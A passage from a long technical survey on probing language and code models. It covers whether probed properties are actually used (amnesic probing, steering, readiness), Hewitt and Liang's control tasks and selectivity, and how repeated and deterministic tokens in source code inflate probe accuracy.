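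The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because it applies only to properties that a linear map can already recover. It doesn't show that all the information a model uses can be recovered linearly. The multilayer perceptrons inside every layer are non-linear and could use information that a linear probe would miss.

In the same study, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo the prime 97, and replaced its linear output step with a multilayer perceptron. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%, where chance is about 1%. In some training runs the model arranged its numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. A linear probe can therefore score low even when the model has the information and uses it.

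### Use, and attempts to remove a property

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the probed property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models can encode properties that their task doesn't require. This is unsurprising in a transformer, since each layer adds to the vector it receives and doesn't have to erase what is already there.

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from a model's vectors and measuring the effect on its output. For example, they tested whether part-of-speech information matters when BERT predicts words. They found that probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much a property mattered to the task.

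The basic step in removing a property is a projection. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has a direction w, and the more a vector h points along w, the more confident the probe is of a "yes". Subtracting that part of the vector gives

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

The original probe can no longer distinguish the two answers. Amnesic probing then trains a new probe on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats the process. Many studies have removed only one direction as a shortcut, and Jiang shows why that is inadequate.

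Suppose a model writes the same yes-or-no answer y into two activations, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Setting that activation to zero gives (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second activation. If the model's next layer reads only the first activation, the model's performance collapses even though the answer is still in the vector. If the next layer reads only the second, performance doesn't change. Neither result shows how the model would perform without the answer.

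The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang trained small four-layer models on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even, combining a sequence of permutations, and tracking the nesting depth of brackets. The models included transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. Across five architectures, three tasks and four training runs of each combination, removing the probe's direction changed a newly trained probe's accuracy by no more than 0.02 in 58 of 60 cases.

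Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, until no linear probe could beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. As a comparison, he removed the same number of random directions. The table gives some of the results. The loss is a share of the model's accuracy above chance, so 0 means accuracy did not fall and 1 means it fell to chance.

| Task and model | Layer (of 4) | Directions removed | Loss, probe's directions | Loss, random directions |
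|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, transformer | 1 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 3 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Odd or even, transformer | 4 | 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 4 | 72 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | 4 | 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing a single direction reduced the models' performance by less than 5%, which would have suggested that the readable information was unimportant. Removing the larger set of directions destroyed most of their performance. This is less surprising in the last layer than it looks, because the property removed there is the model's own answer and little remains except the output step. The bracket-depth result for the transformer is more informative, because three further layers could have made up for the loss but mostly did not.

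One Mamba run had the opposite result. After 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe on the odd-or-even task was almost at chance, but the model lost no accuracy. It must have encoded the information in a non-linear form or computed the answer another way. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that unchanged performance doesn't prove a property is unused, and that erasure may damage other concepts. For example, removing every direction that reveals bracket depth could easily remove information about individual brackets too.

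Jiang also found that the probe scored best at a different layer from the one where removing its direction hurt the model's performance most. In Pythia-160M, a small language model fine-tuned to track bracket depth, the probe did best at the last of twelve layers, with 98.8% accuracy. Removing the direction did the most harm four layers earlier, where performance fell by 30.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. A version of the task on real Python functions showed the same ordering of layers, though its labels were crude. They counted brackets inside strings and comments, and only 7 of the 16 possible depths occurred. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model computes a property at the layer where a probe reads it best.

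### Influence without a readable answer

A model's behaviour can also change in response to something that the usual methods of reading its activations fail to find. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which push a model towards a task such as giving a word's antonym. Each vector is the model's average activation on prompts with worked examples minus its average activation on prompts without them. Nadaf added the vectors to the model's activations on new prompts and measured how often the model gave the right answer.

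For comparison, he tried to read the answer from the unaltered activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. The study covered twelve language tasks, none of them on code, and six models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. He counted each method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and he counted a lens prediction as correct if the right token was among its top ten.

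In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens couldn't decode the answer. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the lens decoded the answer but steering failed, and there were only 3 of these. A non-linear probe decoded the answer in five of the 10, so the information was there in a form that the lens couldn't decode. In the other five, no decoder Nadaf tried succeeded.

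This doesn't show that the models used hidden answers in those five cases, because the added vector may have caused the model to compute an answer that wasn't in the original activations. The two success rates also measure slightly different things. For most tasks, steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens succeeded only if it decoded the answer at the next token. It is safer to conclude that failure to decode an answer is weak evidence of whether an intervention can produce it.

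### When an answer is readable but not yet usable

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared extractability and use on code. They generated 24,300 short Python programs in six families, including loops, conditionals and function calls, each with a single-digit answer. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and repeated the analysis on fifteen other models. At every layer, they tested the vector at the end of the prompt in two ways.

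Chen and colleagues used two tests to study whether an activation vector encoded the answer to a question about code. The first was a linear probe for the answer. For the second, they moved the vector into another prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. They corrected the model's digit probabilities for its preference among digits when it had no transferred vector. If the right digit then had the highest probability, those layers could decode the answer from the vector. Chen and colleagues call the answer "available" when the probe is right and "ready" when both tests succeed on the same vector.

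In the main model, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across all the models, the average gap was between 24% and 42% of depth. The gap partly results from the definitions, which don't allow readiness to come before availability. When the two tests were considered separately, the probe succeeded no later than the other test in 74.2% of samples. The main results also held when an answer had to stay correct for two or three layers in a row, which makes lucky guesses a less likely explanation.

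The difference matters most when programs get harder. When the depth of function calls rose from one to three, the share of programs whose answers became ready and stayed correct to the end fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but the layer at which the probe first found the answer hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at that layer would have missed the failure. In arithmetic programs, more answers became ready and were then lost in later layers, so even readiness at one layer didn't guarantee a correct output.

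Chen and colleagues also took vectors from the layer where the probe first succeeded and put them back into the model's last few layers. Among programs whose answers had never become ready and for which the model did not clearly favour one wrong answer, this corrected 22% to 38%, depending on the family. In those cases, the vector contained information that could support the right answer, but the model's normal computation had failed to produce that answer from it.

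The readiness test uses a stripped prompt, so the later layers can't attend to the code as they can in the original prompt. The model may therefore have been able to use a vector that fails the test if the code had been available, and the gap may overstate how long the model needs before it can use an answer.

### Testing whether CodeT5 uses scope

The scope probe shows that scope, or something closely related to it, is easy to extract from CodeT5. To test whether the model uses this information, we would need a task in which scope affects the output. For example, the model could fill in a hidden variable name where one plausible candidate has already gone out of scope. We would repeatedly remove the scope directions until a newly trained probe did no better than always answering "declared", then count how often the model chose the out-of-scope name.

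A rise in such errors would be evidence of use if removing the same number of random directions caused no similar rise. Bracket depth would also need to be removed on its own, because if that caused the same errors, the model might be relying on depth rather than on the scope of particular variables. If removing scope didn't increase the errors, the model might still have scope in a non-linear form, or it might choose names by a cruder rule, such as favouring the most recent ones. That rule would often pick a valid variable without using scope, even if a probe could read scope from the model's vectors almost perfectly.

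## How control tasks measure memorisation by the probe

A probe memorises its task when it recalls the labels that familiar tokens had in training instead of reading a property from their vectors. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two, so Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how accurate a probe could be through memorisation alone.

### Why a test set doesn't catch it

Probe memorisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones, so it scores much higher on the training set than on the test set. When researchers find this gap, they usually constrain the classifier until the gap closes.

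A probe that memorises its task may show no gap between training and test accuracy. For example, a lookup table that stores one label for each token form will contain the labels of `=` and `return` after a few Python files, and will then label both correctly in every other Python file. By the usual standard it has generalised perfectly, though it has used only the identity of each token. Hewitt and Liang therefore warn that closing the gap does not rule out memorisation.

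### Memorisation by the code model

In most research on code models, "memorisation" means the code model's retention of its own training data, rather than a probe's memorisation of its task. Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021), in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, studied it by giving some or all of the training examples wrong labels at random, which a model can fit only by memorising them. On one task, predicting a method's name from its body, Code2Vec scored nearly the same on its training data whether the names were real or random. Code2Seq, a related model with at most about a tenth as many parameters, couldn't fit the random names as well. The gap between training and test scores followed no consistent pattern as the share of wrong labels increased, so it was a poor sign of memorisation here too.

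Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, generated 20,000 samples from CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found 40,125 different snippets of at least six lines that exactly matched its training data. About 57% of the samples contained copied code, compared with 43% for a version of the model with 110 million parameters. Licence notices and import statements were the most common kinds. But a model can produce an exact match without having stored the text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, point out that a model can continue a predictable pattern, such as a numbered sequence, without having seen that sequence. They found such reconstruction more often in code than in ordinary prose.

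*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by comparing each of four open models with a closely related model, usually an earlier version, that had not yet trained on the data in question. The later model reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the tested functions nearly word for word when the earlier one did not. Running the code revealed another 0.3% to 3.4% that the later model had reproduced in behaviour but not in wording. Some of these may not be memorisation, because the later models had also trained on other new data and may have become better at programming.

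A probe could memorise labels even from the vectors of an untrained network, as long as each token form had a recognisable vector. Hewitt and Liang's method uses random labels, as does the experiment by Rabin and colleagues, but it assigns them to token forms instead of individual examples.

### How to build a control task

A control task is a copy of a probing task in which only the labels are different. The texts, the vectors, the division into training and test sets, the list of possible labels and the design of the probe all stay the same. Hewitt and Liang worked on English, and their main task was to predict a word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. To make the control version, they drew a random label C(v) for each word form v in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of the form keeps that label, so the word xᵢ at position i in a sentence has the control label

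yᵢ = C(xᵢ).

The word "walk", for example, is a verb in "they walk home" and a noun in "a long walk". In the control task, "walk" might be labelled a number in both phrases, and "run" a preposition. Hewitt and Liang drew the control labels with roughly the same frequencies as in the real task, so that guessing would be about equally easy in both, though they say the exact frequencies aren't crucial.

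Nothing about English helps to predict C(v), and the language model computed its vectors without any access to the random labels. The probe has to learn each pairing of form and label from its own training examples. When it meets a vector in the test set, it must identify the word and then give the label it has stored for that word. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well the probe can do by memorisation, and selectivity is the margin by which it does better on the real task:

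selectivity = accuracy on the probing task − accuracy on the control task.

The control task gives every occurrence of a form the same random label, so memorising these labels in training raises the probe's test score, just as memorisation can on the real task. If each occurrence of "walk" had its own random label, nothing learned in training would carry over to the test set, and no probe could beat chance there. The task would then show only whether a probe can store its training examples.

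Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's parent in a grammatical tree, such as "dog" for "the" in "the dog barked". This task has no fixed list of labels, because the answer is a position in the sentence and the possible positions depend on the sentence's length. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word form one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. If "the" were assigned the third rule, every "the" in the data would attach to the last word of its sentence.

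### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a perfect memoriser may score below 100% on a control task, because the test set may contain words that the training set does not. Let s be the share of test tokens whose forms also occur in the training set, and let c be the accuracy of the best possible guess.

1. If a test token's form occurred in training, its control label occurred there too and never changes. A perfect memoriser gets all of these tokens right, which contributes s to its accuracy.
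2. If the form is new, its label was drawn independently of all the others, so nothing in the training set helps. The best strategy is to give the label with the highest probability of being drawn, and this contributes (1 − s)c.

The ceiling is therefore

s + (1 − s)c.

If 95% of the test tokens have familiar forms and the most likely label has a 15% chance of being drawn, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 95.8%. A probe with 93% control accuracy would be close to that ceiling.

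s depends on how the researcher divided the data, not on the model or the probe. In a form-disjoint split, where the training and test sets share no token forms, s is zero and the ceiling falls to chance. Selectivity is then just the accuracy on the real task minus chance, so the control task adds little. Such splits are discussed further in the section on objections to control tasks. In an ordinary split of source code, s is close to one because so many tokens recur in every file.

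To get near the ceiling, a probe also needs vectors that identify the word and enough capacity to store the labels. Capacity matters more on the control task than on the real one. Words with the same part of speech tend to have similar vectors, so the weighted sum for the noun tag can pick out most nouns. Random labels group unrelated words and separate similar ones. They are hard to fit with a linear probe, which has only one weighted sum per label, and easier to fit with a hidden layer, which gives the probe many intermediate features to combine.

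### Similar accuracy, very different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. ELMo starts with a vector for each word based on its spelling, and then two recurrent layers add context by passing information along the sentence in both directions. The probes took the output of the first recurrent layer as input. Hewitt and Liang trained them on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations, and measured accuracy on held-out sentences. For pairs of words, the counterpart of a linear probe is the bilinear probe in the table, which scores each possible parent by multiplying the two words' vectors together through a matrix of weights. The multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. All figures are percentages, and some differences are off by 0.1 because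 of rounding.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parent word | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

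On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The two probes look equally informative if only the real task is measured. But the probe with a hidden layer labelled 92.8% of words correctly when the labels were random, so its 97.3% on real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's result is better evidence, although its 71.2% on the control task is still a lot of memorisation for the simplest probe in common use.

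These figures show how much each probe could memorise, not how much it memorised on the real task. A probe with low selectivity may still have read the part of speech from the vector, but we can't determine this from its accuracy.

The results for the parent task are less clear-cut. The control version has only three simple rules to choose from, whereas finding a word's real parent can be difficult. This probably helps to explain why one probe did better on the control task than on the real one. The multilayer probes were also 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo's vectors contain some information about the tree that a bilinear probe cannot extract. If so, a researcher might reasonably choose a larger probe and try to make it more selective.

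Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes with those of ten probes with one hidden layer. The larger probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often mislabelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes detected the plural ending and the proper name separately, then combined the two into a label that ELMo's representation didn't support. If so, larger probes learn some fine distinctions themselves instead of reading them from the representation.

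### Which restraints reduced memorisation

Hewitt and Liang next tried several ways of limiting a probe. A very small hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer probe's control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its real accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. All the information the probe uses must pass through these 10 units, which are evidently enough to distinguish 45 tags but too few to memorise arbitrary labels for a whole vocabulary. The hidden layers with hundreds of units that were common in earlier studies were far larger than the task needed.

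Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 sentences and then to 400, for the same reason that Karmakar and Robbes capped theirs. However, part of the gain may come from the ceiling, because a smaller training set contains fewer word forms, which lowers s and makes the control task harder for any probe. On the parent task, cutting the data also significantly reduced accuracy on the real labels.

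Weight decay, which penalises a probe for having large weights, worked best on the parent task. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. The right strength was hard to guess in advance. Stopping training early made little difference on parts of speech, but it made the multilayer probes more selective on the parent task.

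Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. It sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, so the probe can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The next table compares selectivity with no restraint, with 40% dropout, and with the restraint Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for each probe. They chose a limit of ten dimensions for the part-of-speech probes and weight decay for the parent-word probes, except the largest, which they limited to 50 hidden units.

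| Task | Probe | No restraint | 40% dropout | Hand-picked restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Parent word | One hidden layer | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Parent word | Two hidden layers | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

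Dropout made three of the four multilayer probes slightly less selective. This may be because many activations contain some information about a word's identity, so the probe can still recognise the word when some of them are missing. Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes, and on the parent task it gave the bilinear probe about twice the selectivity of the hand-picked setting. The table is therefore evidence against relying on dropout to stop a multilayer probe from memorising, but not against using dropout in general.

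### Which layer is better?

Earlier researchers had found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and often concluded that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang ran the control task on both layers. They also added a baseline that puts an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's ordinary starting vectors, the same design as Hernández López and colleagues' CodeBERT with random layers. The control accuracies below are calculated from the other two figures.

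| Vectors | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer scores 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small accuracy advantage may come from making words easier for the probe to identify, rather than from encoding more grammar. The first layer is closer to the starting vectors, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

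The second layer's real accuracy is lower, so its higher selectivity comes entirely from the drop in control accuracy. This doesn't show that the layer represents parts of speech better, because a layer could become more selective just by losing information about which word is which. The comparison does show that a difference of 0.6 points in accuracy is too small to rank two layers when they differ by 6 points in how easily a probe can memorise from them.

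The comparison with the untrained layer is stronger evidence for the value of control tasks. ELMo's second layer has only 0.3 points higher part-of-speech accuracy than the untrained layer with a linear probe, and 0.1 points lower with a probe that has a hidden layer. But memorising from the second layer is much harder, with a control accuracy of 65.2% for the linear probe, against 75.7% on the untrained layer. If the probe can't rely as heavily on word identity and still does equally well, the second layer's vectors probably contain other information that helps, even though accuracy alone suggests that training taught the layer nothing about parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when they found that trained models clearly outperformed untrained ones if the probes had less training data.

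On the parent task, the trained layers already had higher accuracy than the untrained layer, and the control task changed the comparison less. A bilinear probe scored 79.9% with the untrained layer (selectivity −4.3), 89.7% with layer 1 (selectivity 6.7) and 84.5% with layer 2 (selectivity 6.2). Layer 1 was slightly ahead on both measures, although layer 2 was more selective when the probe had a hidden layer.

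### Control tasks since ELMo

Researchers still use control tasks for natural-language data. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer built one for part-of-speech tagging in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. They tested seven transformer models, using probes with a hidden layer of 50 units. For each model and language, they reported selectivity at the best layer, which ranged from −0.82 for AfriBERTa on Igbo to 43.13 for Nguni-XLMR-large on isiXhosa. They attribute the low scores on Igbo to the shortage of related languages in the models' training data.

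That may be right, but selectivity is hard to compare between languages. AfriBERTa had no isiXhosa in its training data, yet its selectivity on isiXhosa was 30.87, higher than that of any of the seven models on any of the other five languages. Knowledge of isiXhosa is unlikely to explain this. A language with many long, inflected words has more forms that appear only in the test set, which lowers the highest control accuracy a probe can reach. Aduah and Meyer also represented each word by the vector of its first subtoken, which may make long words harder to identify and their labels harder to memorise. Comparisons within one language are safer because all the models are tested on the same data. On Hausa, for example, AfroLM reached 26.55 and no other model exceeded 16.56.

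Aduah and Meyer did not use control tasks for their other two properties, the topic of a news article and the names of people and places. A control task assigns a random label to each word form, which makes no sense when the label belongs to a whole article, and it isn't obvious how to do this for a name of several words. For these two properties, they compared the models with untrained networks instead.

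*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes a control task that assigns one random tag to each word form, for probes on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to probes that predict a number, such as a word's probability, from the activations of two Pythia language models.

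Control tasks can also assign random labels by position instead of by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on vectors from the step-by-step reasoning of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a vector will recover an answer when inserted into another run of the model. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One control task therefore gives all the vectors at a position the same random label.

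A second control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe that uses only the position does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Any advantage on the real labels must come from differences between vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

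## Why repeated and deterministic tokens inflate probe accuracy

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. How much memorising helps on the real task depends on the data, and in source code it can help a great deal. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to tokens they call deterministic and repetitive. A token is deterministic if its form alone determines its label, as `=` always has the label EQUAL. It is repetitive if its form occurs so often that the probe has already seen it in training when it appears in the test set. Memorisation works best when a token is both, because the probe has then seen the form before and the label it memorised is still correct.

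### Tokens whose form fixes their label

Let T be a token's label, F its form and R its representation. Once we know the form, the most that the representation can add about the label is

I(T; R | F) = H(T | F) − H(T | F, R) ≤ H(T | F).

A deterministic token's form determines its label, so the conditional entropy H(T | F) is zero and the representation cannot add any information about the label. When a probe labels `=` correctly, this is evidence only that the vector identifies the token.

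Whether a token is deterministic depends on the label set as well as the programming language. In Python, `*` multiplies two numbers in `a * b` but unpacks a list in `f(*a)`. A tokenizer labels both STAR, so a probe can predict the label from the symbol alone. If the labels instead describe the symbol's role in the syntax tree, `*` has two possible labels, and the probe needs context to choose between them.

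Token tagging is an extreme case. A tokenizer reads characters without building a syntax tree, so spelling decides almost every label. `total` is always a NAME and `8192` is always a NUMBER, just as each bracket or operator always gets the same label. Line breaks are a small exception in Python, because a break that ends a statement has a different label from one inside brackets. For nearly all other tokens, the probe's accuracy depends mainly on whether the same spelling appeared in its training data.

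### How often the forms recur

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) divides the vocabulary of code into closed and open categories. Closed categories, such as keywords, operators and punctuation, have a fixed membership. Open categories, such as names, strings and numbers, keep growing as more code is collected. English has a similar division between words like "the" or "and" and words like nouns or verbs. The corpora had between 12 and 20 million tokens each. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the paper's reported open-category share.

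| Language | Different token forms | Closed-category tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 283,255 | 61.5 |
| C | 306,901 | 58.8 |
| Clojure | 563,610 | 49.9 |
| Ruby | 862,575 | 47.7 |
| English | 241,138 | 46.9 |
| Haskell | 473,065 | 43.5 |

About three in five Java tokens belong to closed categories, and a lookup table would learn the common ones from a few files. The corpora did not include Python. Ruby may be the best guide to Python, since it also omits most braces and semicolons, and just under half of Ruby tokens belong to closed categories.

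That is hardly more than in English, so the number of closed-category tokens can't fully explain the difference between code and English. Whether a token can take more than one label also matters. A part-of-speech probe has to distinguish the English pronoun "that" from the conjunction "that", whereas a tokenizer has only one label for `{`.

The open part of the vocabulary is sizable. All five programming languages had more distinct forms than English, which *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) attributes to programmers inventing new identifiers. The paper also reports that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, but that figure measures how well the next token can be predicted from the ones before it. A probe already has the token's own vector, so this kind of predictability doesn't directly help it.

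Casalnuovo and colleagues found that single open-category tokens recur about as much in code as in English. Code is clearly more repetitive than English only in sequences of two or three tokens. The general repetitiveness of code is therefore weaker evidence for probe memorisation than it seems, at least for names. Names do recur in three more specific ways that matter to a probe.

Programmers use a name heavily in one place and then rarely elsewhere. Casalnuovo and colleagues compared an ordinary statistical predictor with one that also kept counts from the last 5,000 tokens. The recent counts reduced uncertainty about the next token by between 1.2 and 2.0 bits in the five programming languages they tested, but didn't reduce it at all in English. If training and test examples come from the same file or project, the two sets are likely to share many names.

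Names also follow conventions. Sharma and colleagues note that popular GitHub projects use similar variable names, such as `template_name` and `template_filename`, or `sorting_order` and `boot_order`. A lookup table of full names would treat each of these as new. But a probe usually receives an average over subtokens, so if `order` is familiar, part of the vector for `boot_order` will be too, even when the full name is new.

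Finally, programmers copy whole files. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) looked for near-duplicates in ten collections of code by comparing the names and literal values in each pair of files. The share of duplicates ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, even though the collections' creators had already tried to remove exact copies. In one large Java collection, a random split by file would leave 24.1% of the test files with a near-duplicate in the training set. Splitting by project reduced this to 8.9%.

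Allamanis also trained a simple language model on JavaScript and tested it with and without the files that had duplicates in the training set. Without those files, its accuracy fell from 55.1% to 49.1% on all tokens and from 17.7% to 8.6% on identifiers. The same pattern is likely in probing. Copied files make little difference to a probe's accuracy on `=`, which is in the training set anyway, but they mean that rare names in the test set also appear in the training set. This matters most when different names have different labels, such as when a probe classifies names as classes or methods.

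Those collections are old, and large training pipelines now routinely remove near-duplicates, but some repetition survives. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) ran the script used to clean The Stack, a large public collection of code, on current snapshots of 31 repositories, and the script removed 16.5% of the bytes. In a separate sample of 306 repositories, after this kind of cleaning, a median of 4.5% of a repository's source code still consisted of passages of at least 128 bytes copied from its other files.

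Duplication is far higher in collections that include old versions of files, because each edit leaves most of a file unchanged. By Chopra's count, all the versions of a typical repository's files add up to about 19 times the size of its latest code. Coding agents also produce many versions of the same program, so it was important that Silva and colleagues kept all runs on one task on the same side of the split.

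Chopra measured files and bytes, not token forms, so his results can't show how many test tokens a probe has already seen. Removing duplicates, even with better tools, won't eliminate repeated tokens, because two programs with no copied passage in common will still both contain `=`, `(` and `return`.

### How a probe recognises a token

To use a memorised label, a probe must identify the input token from its vector. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how easy this is at each layer. They trained linear probes to pick the input token from the model's whole vocabulary. Each probe transformed a layer's vector and chose the token whose starting vector was closest to the result. The models included recent versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

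The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Performance then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Comparing each layer with the starting vectors may favour the early layers, and the text was English from Wikipedia, not code. But the strong result in early layers is what one would expect from the running sum inside a transformer. If e(v) is the starting vector for form v and r is everything that later modules have added, then, again leaving out some rescaling, h = e(v) + r. A linear probe's score for label t is therefore

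A_t · e(v) + A_t · r + b_t,

where A_t is the probe's row of weights for that label and b_t is its offset. The first term depends only on the form (and in some models on its position). Training can make it large for EQUAL whenever v is `=`, whatever the surrounding code may be. In early layers, r has had little chance to obscure it.

The offset b is useful for forms that were not in the probe's training data. If b is highest for NAME, the probe predicts NAME whenever no other label has a strong score. It then behaves like a short list of known symbols with a default label for everything else.

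Tokens are harder to identify from the middle layers, but a probe could still score well there by recognising them. Rizwan and colleagues' probes had to pick one token out of an entire vocabulary, whereas a token-tagging probe need only separate a few dozen common symbols from the rest. Still, if the same decline occurs in code models, a high score in a middle layer is somewhat better evidence than the same score in the first layer. Hernández López and colleagues got their best results on whole syntax trees from the middle layers, where a probe that only recognised tokens would not be expected to do best.

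### A lookup table on two lines of code

Allamanis recommended including naive memorisation methods among the baselines, because a surprisingly good result from one is a sign of duplicated data. For token probes, the natural choice is a lookup baseline, which uses no model. It returns the label most often seen with a token form in training, or the most common label overall if the form is unseen.

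Suppose the training set is one line of Python:

`total = total + price * 2`

It contains seven tokens and six forms. Three of the tokens are names, so NAME is the default. The test set is another line:

`total = cost * 2`

| Test token | In the training line? | Lookup answer | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | Yes | NAME | Correct | Correct |
| `=` | Yes | EQUAL | Correct | Correct |
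| `cost` | No | NAME (default) | Correct | Correct only by chance |
| `*` | Yes | STAR | Correct | Correct |
| `2` | Yes | NUMBER | Correct | Correct |

In the last column, the lookup table has learned random control labels instead. It still labels the four tokens seen in training correctly, but the training data contains no information about the label for `cost`.

The lookup baseline scores 100% on the real labels and at least 80% on the control labels, depending on how often it guesses `cost` correctly. If there are 44 equally likely labels, as in a detailed token-tagging task, the expected control accuracy is 80.5% and selectivity is 19.5 points. If the control labels have the same frequencies as the real ones in the training line, guessing NAME for `cost` is right three times in seven. Expected control accuracy then rises to 88.6% and selectivity falls to 11.4 points.

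A probe can therefore score perfectly on the real task without a code model, so accuracy alone greatly overstates what the probe has found. Selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's measure, is also positive, even though there was no representation that could encode anything. It correctly shows that memorisation could explain most of the score, but the rest isn't necessarily evidence of encoding.

We can see where the leftover comes from by writing it out for any set of deterministic tokens. Let s again be the share of test tokens with familiar forms, and let g and c be the accuracy of the default answer on new forms in the real task and the control task. The lookup baseline's selectivity is

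[s + (1 − s)g] − [s + (1 − s)c] = (1 − s)(g − c).

In the example, s is 0.8 and g is 1. Source code tends to make g high because, once the probe has seen all the operators and keywords, any new form must be a name, a string or a number. If most new forms are names, predicting NAME will usually be right.

When s is close to one, this formula gives a selectivity near zero. A real linear probe can still have high selectivity, because it lacks the capacity to memorise every random label. Python has 35 reserved keywords and a few dozen operators and brackets. On the real task, a probe could do well by recognising those and labelling almost everything else a name. The control task requires far more memorisation, because it gives each of perhaps thousands of names its own random label.

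The gap between the two scores could therefore reflect how much easier the real labels are to memorise. English has some of this problem too, since Hewitt and Liang's real labels also group similar words together, but the problem is probably worse when one label covers all names and many others cover a single symbol each.

### Names with two roles, new strings and the keyword `match`

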